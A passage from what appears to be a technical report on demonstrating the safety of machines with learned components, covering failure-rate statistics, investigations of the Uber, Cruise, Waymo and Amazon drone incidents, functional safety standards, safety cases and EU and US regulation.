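Setting this to 0.05 gives λ*n* = ln 20, or about 3.0. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a failure-free run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound is therefore 3/*n*, as it was for missed deadlines.

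The hotel trial ran the network for 270 hours, in 15 sessions of 18 hours. Even if nothing went seriously wrong, the true rate of serious events could have been as high as one in 90 hours, or about one every four days. The six-person trial had no serious adverse events in 1,008 hours, which rules out only rates above about one every two weeks. Showing that such events happen less than once in ten years of use would require about 30 people to use the device for a year without one.

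Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million hours requires about three million hours of operation without a failure. Running day and night, one machine would take 342 years to reach that total, and a thousand machines would take 125 days. A single failure in that time raises the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6 per million hours, and the fleet then needs about 4.7 million hours in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back down to one per million.

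A large fleet accumulates operating hours quickly, but many of those hours cover similar conditions. A thousand robots that run only from May to September never encounter an icy loading dock, and five months of operation can't show how a motor behaves after two years. The record also omits any failure that nobody notices. If an insulin pump gives a slightly excessive dose and the person happens to eat a biscuit, the hour may be recorded as failure-free.

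### What a software update does to the record

The bound applies to the machine as it was during those hours. An update may change the failure rate, so strictly speaking the count starts again at zero. Even an update that doesn't retrain the model can matter, since Rane found that two 8-bit builds of the same model can disagree.

Suppose a fleet runs for 100,000 hours a week with one serious failure per million hours, and an update raises the rate to five per million. The expected number of failures in the first week is only 0.5, so there is a 61% chance that no serious failure occurs. The company would take even longer to notice the change if it added the new hours to the fleet's long and mostly clean history.

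Operating hours from before an update still provide some useful evidence if the company can show which parts the update did not change. For example, the record of a separate braking monitor still applies if its code is unchanged and the new model does not put it in new situations more often.

Waymo pools the data from all its software versions because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group, and it says recent miles dominate the total anyway. Quartz put the distance through March 2026 at over 220 million miles, so the cars drove roughly 50 million, nearly a fifth of the total, in the next three months. At the overall rate, the cars would be expected to have about 34 injury crashes over that distance, enough to reveal a version that doubled the rate, but only about 0.5 serious crashes. A version that tripled the rate of serious crashes would have about a one in five chance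 of causing none in three months. Waymo therefore evaluates each release before putting it on the road and uses the crash record as a later check.

### Incidents without hours or miles

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a measure of use, but the measure of use is often missing. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any robotaxi company except Waymo, because the others do not publish their driverless mileage. Its data contain 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but without the distance driven, readers cannot tell from these counts which company's cars were safer. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion."

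San Francisco was a partial exception in the early years, because companies reported some of their miles to a California regulator. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used these figures and found that automated cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often as Uber drivers. The data for cars without a safety driver covered only about one million miles from Waymo and three quarters of a million from Cruise.

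*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes overall, their share shrinks. In Waymo's data, it shrinks from 39% of injury crashes to 8%. This method needs no mileage data, but the mix would stay the same if a company's crashes of every type doubled.

Injury records for warehouse robots and medical devices also lack a measure of how much the machines were used. American workplace injury logs record the hours employees worked, but not the hours a robot ran or whether a neural network controlled it. The US database of medical-device incidents collects reports of harm, but not the number of devices in use. Hudson and colleagues do report usage for Amazon's stowing robot, which made more than 500,000 placements. If none of those placements had injured anyone, the true rate could still be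 as high as six injuries per million. A low rate would also partly reflect how rarely people enter the workcell.

Some devices are better judged by how often they have faced the situation that matters than by how many hours they have run. For a camera that stops a machine when someone comes too close, the relevant count is the number of times a person approached, because a million hours with the area empty are no evidence that it detects people. Showing that the camera misses fewer than one approach in 10,000 takes about 30,000 approaches without a miss, or about four years at 20 approaches a day. Similarly, hours of cruising at altitude are weak evidence about the few seconds in which a delivery drone lowers a parcel next to a customer.

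## Accident investigations

An accident investigation reconstructs a single event from sensor logs, video, software records and interviews. The reconstruction's credibility depends partly on who investigated. An independent agency examined Uber's fatal 2018 crash, whereas Cruise commissioned the main reports on its 2023 crash. Most public information about Waymo's recent problems comes from Waymo and California's regulator.

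### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s) with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the system made of her:

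| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
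| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors first detected the woman from about 107 m away, and the car could have stopped in less than 30 m, so a faster computer would have made no difference. The trouble began with her changing classification, and the surrounding software made it much worse. To predict an object's path, that software combined the object's class with its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It then treated an unknown object as stationary, and it could assume that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software kept discarding the measurements that showed this. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

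The NTSB does not say in its description of the classifier whether it was a trained neural network, though such classifiers were common by 2018.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but it didn't warn the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

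When the emergency began, the car was about 22 m from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. If Uber had removed only the delay, and the software had started braking at once to soften the impact, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, by a rough calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes. Uber's limits allowed the braking force to build up only slowly. Uber later raised the limit on this rate to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

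The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but they suggest that a simpler independent system could have prevented the death.

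Only the operator was left to prevent the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

The software involved in this crash is no longer in use. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, the system kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, accounted for people crossing the road anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking. Volvo's braking system stayed on, each car again had a crew of two, and the cars drove no faster than 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided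 the woman. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m. Cruise (2024) released two reports in one document. In the first, the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators. In the second, the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes, though Cruise blacked out parts of that report. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into one timeline and disputed some of their conclusions.

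The pedestrian stepped into a crosswalk against the signal, crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. While she was in the taxi's lane, the taxi more than doubled its speed because a learned model predicted that she would leave the lane in time. She did, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane then hit her without braking. The taxi's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not whether they would hit each other.

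| Time relative to the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | The taxi moves off again |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the taxi |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good |

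Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely if the software had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact. The software commanded it about half a second later, when it had lost track of her as a pedestrian and detected only that something occupied the road. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation, because the taxi could have begun reacting to the first collision 2.9 seconds before impact.

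After the impact, a separate part of the software classified the collision using the positions of tracked objects just before contact. The pedestrian was lying so close to the taxi that the relevant lidars could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but its rule for a side collision was to pull over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this, and the taxi drove on with her underneath.

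A side camera recorded the pedestrian's legs throughout. The taxi's software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. It ended the manoeuvre only because one wheel had turned more than the others, which it treated as a vehicle fault. Without that stop, the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 m. Exponent found no evidence of failed hardware or a software fault, so the parts apparently worked as designed. It is unclear from the public text whether the collision detector was a learned model.

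The taxi's onboard system acted too quickly for remote staff to intervene. Staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the taxi had stood still for only 50 milliseconds before moving again. Even with a perfect connection, nobody could have assessed the accident in that time. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited briefly for the remote staff, and suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly.

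The remote staff could not prevent the dragging, and the company made poor use of what those staff knew. According to interview notes, one of them could "see and hear the bumps". Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, and a bystander called them two minutes later. The first message to staff about the dragging came at 3:45 the next morning, when an engineer who had looked at the remote centre's data posted in the company's chat channel for the incident.

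The law firm worked for Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the firm's report leaves out GM's internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. The account of the dragging is still fairly strong evidence, because it is based on time-stamped logs and video and is unflattering to the company.

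California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the company had not told the department about the dragging. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 vehicles and says that the taxi would have stayed where it was with the new software. Cruise had ceased operating by the time the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation in January 2025, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025).

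### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut, 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. But Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

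Waymo's cars sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation before they proceed, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains. The San Francisco power outage "created a concentrated spike in these requests", according to a Waymo statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Replies took longer, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

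A team that is large enough on an ordinary day can fall behind quickly when requests surge. In a hypothetical example, 50 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 100 a minute. At 20 requests a minute, a car hardly ever waits. At 150 a minute, the queue grows by 50 every minute, and after 20 minutes the next car waits ten minutes for an answer. Waiting cars can also create more work. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers may have to release them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

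The cars' models ran on board, but the cars were not permitted to proceed without an answer from staff, so a faster onboard computer would not have shortened the queue of requests. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests, but its published explanation does not separate that effect from any effect of lost connections. More staff would shorten the queue but would not help a car that can't reach them.

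Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, IoT Insider reports. According to Smart Cities Dive, an update gives the cars information about regional power cuts to help them handle dark traffic signals more decisively. That information presumably has to reach a car before its connection fails. With fewer checks, people also have fewer chances to catch mistakes, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many wrong decisions the checks used to prevent.

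### Waymo on California's freeways, 2026

In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a section of Route 101 near Burlingame closed for construction. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Starting November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes a DMV spokesperson citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones".

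Similar incidents had occurred on May 18, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop them from driving into highway construction zones. The November incidents happened after the company had tried to fix the problem. For cars that receive software updates, a recall may mean only that the company has changed the program. It does not prove that the change works on the road, and Cruise's statement about its own update does not prove that the update works either.

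Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV's restriction stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. By November 30, Waymo had issued two more safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to the car news site Carscoops.

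The public statements do not establish the technical cause. The cars may have failed to detect cones or signs, relied on an outdated map, or detected the closure and misjudged which lanes it covered. In any of these cases, either a learned model or the rules around it could have been responsible. It is also unclear whether the cars asked remote workers for help. Nothing published so far suggests that slow inference or a lost connection was the cause.

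Three cars in the same closure are weaker evidence of a high failure rate than three separate incidents would be, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. This also increases the danger to a road crew, since one error can send several vehicles towards the workers.

### A delivery drone and an industrial robot

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024. According to NTSB documents, the lidar that measures height gave false readings in light rain, indicating that the drones had landed, so the software cut power to their motors. The drones were about 66 m and 56 m up. A recent software update had made such false readings more likely.

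An older Amazon drone had switches on its underside that confirmed contact with the ground, but the MK30 did not. Amazon rejected the argument that these switches would have prevented the crashes, and said it had since added further sensor checks. The onboard software stopped the motors without any involvement from a network connection or remote worker. The public account does not suggest that a learned model was involved. The case is still relevant because a learned height estimate could cause the same accident if the software cut the motors without a second check.

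In November 2023, an industrial robot in South Korea that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets seized a man who was inspecting its sensor and crushed him against a conveyor belt, killing him. News reports said that the robot had failed to tell him from a box, but they did not establish that it used an image classifier. A simple sensor that detects whether anything is on the belt would also respond to a person. Without details of the software, the death is better evidence of the danger of working on a live robot than of the danger of neural networks.

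### Comparing the causes

| Case | Wrong perception or prediction | Late action | Unsuitable fallback | Dependence on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Yes | Yes, partly by design | Yes, waiting for the operator | Yes, in the car |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes | Yes, by about half a second | Yes, pulling over | No, the taxi moved before staff could act |
| Waymo, power cut | Not established | Yes, cars waited for replies | Yes, stopping in traffic | Yes, remote |
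| Waymo, freeways | Probable, details not public | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Amazon drones | Yes, a false height | No | Yes, stopping the motors | No |

In both accidents, the harm resulted from perception errors combined with how the rest of the software handled them. Uber's classifier was uncertain, and the software around it repeatedly discarded earlier measurements as a result. Cruise's software had recorded a pedestrian being hit a few metres away but did not use this information in selecting its response. A more accurate model would have helped in both cases, but so would a rule that kept old measurements in Uber's case or prevented movement after an unexplained impact in Cruise's.

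Delay was harmful in some of these situations and would have been useful in others, so no fixed waiting time can suit them all. Uber's car covered about 19 m during the second in which its software suppressed braking. Cruise's taxi was standing still, so a pause of several seconds would have done little more than block a lane. At the dark intersections, one short wait by a Waymo car was harmless, but long waits by many cars at once obstructed traffic across the city.

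The fallbacks were unsuitable because their designers had made assumptions that turned out to be false. They assumed that nobody would be under the car when it pulled over, that the drone would be on the ground when its motors stopped, and that Uber's operator would be attentive. Each assumption nearly always holds, so ordinary driving or flying gives little warning that it can fail. The car industry calls its version of a safe state a "minimal risk condition", which can hide the problem because, as Koopman points out, the formal definition requires only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk.

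Human help failed for different reasons at Uber, Cruise and Waymo. The person in Uber's car had the time and the controls to intervene but was not watching. Cruise's remote staff were watching within seconds but could not act in time, and Waymo's remote staff received too many requests at once. A company that plans to rely on remote workers needs to test how quickly they can understand a scene, and what happens when all the vehicles in a district need help at the same time.

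None of these investigations identified slow inference, a compressed model or a flipped bit as the cause. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures, and Exponent looked for hardware failures at Cruise and found none. This is only weak evidence that such faults are rare. Investigators can easily confirm that a computer crashed, but a single wrong classification looks much the same whether it came from poor training, quantization or a bit flip that has since disappeared. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need to rerun the exact program on the stored inputs, using the same type of chip.

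### How often such failures occur

Case reports start with an accident, so they cannot show how often similar situations occurred with the same software and did not end in an accident. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, and its operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Nobody can tell from the crash how often the software had misclassified those people, because an attentive operator would have braked and prevented an accident.

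Cruise estimated that, without the update, its cars might have had a similar crash, bad enough to risk severe injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was only about 5% to 39%. Cruise may have been unlucky, or the estimate may have been too optimistic, and one crash is too little evidence to tell which.

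Accident counts can differ between sources. Quinn Emanuel's report repeats Cruise's statement that the October crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. NHTSA later counted five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or types of driving.

Severe or well-publicised accidents also attract more attention. A driver's video of the Waymo on Interstate 280 spread widely, but the same manoeuvre on an empty road might have gone unnoticed. The power cut also drew wide coverage, but it would hardly affect Waymo's crash rate, which excludes blocked streets.

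Records of near misses can fill part of this gap. NHTSA's review of Cruise covered 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision. The other 1,108 could show how often the software made a similar error without a collision, if the company recorded them consistently and published how far its cars had driven.

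## The evidence that standards and regulators require

Fleet records and accident reports become available only once a machine is in use. Before that, its maker has to argue that it is safe enough to sell. For most machines the argument relies on functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. This definition comes from *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, known as TR 5469.

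The maker starts by listing hazards, for example that a warehouse vehicle hits someone. If a design change cannot remove a hazard, the maker adds a safety function, such as stopping when a person is in the way, and sets a limit on how often that function may fail. The maker then has to show that the function stays within the limit. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, divides the limits into safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849, which covers the control systems of machinery, uses performance levels (PL). For functions in frequent or continuous use, the bands are:

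| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | PL a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | None |

A dangerous failure is one that disables the protection, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

For the warehouse vehicle, suppose that a collision could cause permanent injury, that people are often nearby, and that they can usually step aside. ISO 13849 then requires PL d, so the whole stopping function must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. In an invented example, the laser scanner has 0.8 dangerous failures per ten million hours, the safety controller 0.2, and the brakes with their switches 2.0. The total of 3 per ten million hours is within the limit. One vehicle running day and night would lose its protection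 about once in 380 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would have such a failure about every 139 days. The standard also requires a suitable structure, usually two channels or regular self-tests, so that one broken part is unlikely to disable the function unnoticed.

By the 3/*n* rule, showing through operation alone that a system meets the PL d limit would take about three million hours without a failure. Adding up component failure rates is much quicker, and it works because hardware fails roughly at random, at rates its makers approximately know. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming mistake gives the same wrong result whenever the same situation occurs, so IEC 61508 prescribes ways to prevent and find mistakes instead of assigning software a failure rate. These include written requirements, code reviews and tests for each requirement, and they become stricter at higher safety levels.

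### Why learned models fit badly

A neural network's errors are mostly systematic, like programming mistakes. If one copy of a network misses a person in a picture, a second copy will miss the same person, whereas two laser scanners rarely break in the same hour. Duplicating the hardware therefore helps against a flipped bit but not against the network's systematic errors.

Martín and colleagues explain that TR 5469 proposes letting several different networks vote. If each of three networks misses 1% of people and the misses are independent, a majority vote misses only about 0.03% of people. But if half of each network's misses are people whom all three miss, the vote misses at least 0.5%, about 17 times as many. Networks trained on similar pictures may well miss the same people.

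The methods for ordinary software also depend on having a specification. An engineer can write that a light curtain must detect a 30 mm rod anywhere in its field within 20 milliseconds, and a tester can check that. Nobody can describe "a person" in a camera image as completely, so developers supply examples, and the training data become part of the specification. If the data include no crouching people, the requirement to detect them is missing too. ISO/IEC list the lack of a prior specification as a verification problem, along with limited test coverage and the difficulty of separating one behaviour of a model from the rest. They also warn that adding examples of common situations can bias a model away from rare but real ones.

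*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) states that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings engineers cannot analyse. Statistical testing could in theory fill the gap, but its use for safety software is controversial.

The required failure rate is also hard to meet and to demonstrate. If a person steps in front of the vehicle twice an hour, a detector that misses one approach in 10,000 fails 200 times as often as PL d allows. Strictly, that limit applies to hardware failures, not wrong classifications. To meet the same limit, the detector could miss at most one approach in two million, and showing this would take about six million approaches without a miss.

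### Standards in late 2026

TR 5469 contains advice but no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. It classifies AI technology by how far existing safety standards can apply to it. Where they can't, it suggests other measures, including a supervisor that keeps the machine within safe limits, much like a Simplex monitor.

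Ladkin objects that the report describes AI as a model that an ordinary algorithm uses to produce something like a prediction. This description does not fit NASA's experiments with a modified F-15, in which a neural network altered the commands to the aircraft's controls. The objection seems to apply to VLA models too, since they output movements. However, the report gives prediction only as an example of an output, so its general advice may still be useful.

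The successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as a companion to existing functional safety standards. The comment period on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a committee draft with examples, closed in April 2026. In June, NVIDIA still called the specification "upcoming".

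*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) gives an idea of the working group's direction. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, worries about developers who put data into a system and are satisfied if it behaves well. The working group wants developers to manage requirements and versions and to prove that their concept is valid.

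For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers harm from faults, while ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. ISO 21448 addresses events like the Cruise crash, in which Exponent found no hardware or software fault. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance on AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) argue that it is more than a "patch-like accommodation of AI" within conventional methods.

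Industrial robots have a full standard. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), or ISO 10218-1, covers the robot, and a second part covers its installation. Both replaced editions from 2011, and Europe has adopted them, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*. The two parts specify safety functions such as protective stops and speed limits, which can protect people regardless of which software plans the robot's movements.

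A protective stop can end with the power off, which would make a two-legged robot fall over. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) covers robots that need active control to stay balanced. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Novanta, a company participating in the work, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so the standard may not be ready before mid-2028. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, not to humanoids in homes.

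### Safety cases

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the maker to write a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence. An independent assessor examines it. The standard sets no failure rate and prescribes no particular test. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was its main author.

For the warehouse vehicle, one claim might be that it stops before reaching a person. This depends on further claims that the scanner detects a leg at 4 m, the computer responds in time, and the brakes slow the vehicle at 1 m/s². The evidence would be the scanner's certificate, timing measurements and brake tests, and the stated assumptions would include a dry floor. The maker also chooses indicators that would reveal a false assumption once the vehicle is in use, such as the share of stops that took longer than calculated.

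A safety case can combine offline tests, robot trials and a proof about a monitor. It also requires the maker to write down assumptions like those that failed at Uber and Cruise. But people who set out to argue that a product is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, in which 14 people died. He found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

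### European law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers industrial robots and warehouse vehicles but not cars or aircraft. Makers can assess many machines themselves, but six categories need an outside assessment, according to the European Parliament's summary. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

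It is unclear whether this includes a network that stops learning before sale. The everyday meaning of "self-evolving" suggests that it doesn't, as do the regulation's mentions of a "learning phase" and an "intended evolution" of the machine. Intertek (2025), a product-testing company, reads the phrase as covering most learned components, even frozen ones, arguing that they evolved during training. Intertek could gain business from this reading, but a cautious maker may follow it anyway. The list of categories can also change. Draft minutes from the European Commission (2026) record that participants in an expert meeting asked whether a current study might lead to a change in the list.

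Other provisions prohibit a self-evolving control system from acting outside its defined task and space, and require it to record data on its safety decisions and keep the data for a year. Machines must also log safety software uploaded after sale and keep the log for five years. A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard, as it could if a robot kept following its last command after losing Wi-Fi.

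The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed these duties. For AI in regulated products, they now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. Under the amendments reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by the same date. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet, so from January 2027 makers may have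 to meet its general safety requirements without such standards.

The new definition of a safety component excludes AI used solely for purposes such as automation or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A VLA model that sorts parts behind a locked fence is probably excluded, but the same model in an open workspace may not be. A maker could presumably argue that a reliable conventional safeguard keeps the model's failures from endangering anyone. If regulators accept this argument, makers will have a legal as well as a technical reason to install such safeguards.

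### American rules for vehicles and medical devices

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, such as those for brakes and lights, and NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale. It collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls. Federal regulators therefore receive much of the evidence about driving models only after the cars are on the road. States handle permits for driverless cars, which is why California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

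The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually requires evidence before a company can sell a medical device. The maker of an insulin controller can often meet this requirement by showing that the controller is about as safe and effective as a device already on the market. The University of Virginia's neural network imitates an established algorithm, so a maker would have an obvious product to compare it with. For a riskier device, the FDA generally expects clinical trials.

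### Updates

An assessment applies only to the version that the assessor examined. Retraining a model creates a new version, and so does changing the compiler or chip. Rane found that even two 8-bit builds of the same model can give different outputs. Ladkin's mailing-list post *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review* cites a Cambridge group that got networks with different behavior by reordering the same training data.

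When engineers change ordinary safety software, IEC 61508 requires them to work out what the change could affect and to retest those parts. For example, a new battery display may not require new brake tests. But retraining a network can alter every weight, so nobody can tell in advance which behaviours have stayed the same, and the maker has to repeat all the tests on the new build. IEC 61508 also requires evidence about compilers, because a faulty compiler can introduce errors into the finished program.

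Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates or increases a danger, and that requires certain new protective measures. A warehouse owner who fine-tunes a robot's model could therefore become its legal manufacturer. An update that the original manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, even if it makes the model worse, but the manufacturer is still responsible for the machine's safety.

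The AI Act generally exempts high-risk products already on the market when its new duties begin, but a significant design change ends the exemption. A company might therefore keep an old model in its product even when it has a safer one.

The FDA handles frequent updates through the predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022. In its application, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again.

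A plan for an insulin controller might allow retraining on data from new patients. The maker could release the new version only if its doses on a fixed test set were almost the same as the old version's, and never higher when blood sugar was below 70 mg/dL. Extending the device to young children would fall outside this plan. Such plans suit small, foreseeable changes. However, a fixed test set can miss rare errors, and developers who reuse it for every update may gradually fit the model to it.

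### Whether to certify learned perception

Some engineers keep learned models out of safety functions. A model may recognise objects and plan movements, but a laser scanner, a simple controller and the brakes prevent collisions, and the maker certifies only those parts. Developers can then update the model as long as the safeguard's assumptions still hold, and they don't have to prove how rarely it makes mistakes.

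Other engineers argue that such safeguards are too crude. A scanner cannot tell a person from a pallet, so the robot stops for both. A car in traffic cannot stop for everything within its braking distance, so its safety depends on recognising other road users and predicting where they will go. Kindermann notes that after an accident today, people would ask an engineer why a safety system used AI, but one day they may ask why it did not, if AI would have prevented the accident. Kindermann reports that some people say this change will never happen, while others say it already has, perhaps for simpler tasks.

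In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a combination of hardware and software for building safety systems. The company argues that robots should make quick, intelligent decisions and not just freeze when someone comes close (eWeek, *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans*, 2026), and it sells the computers they would need to do so.

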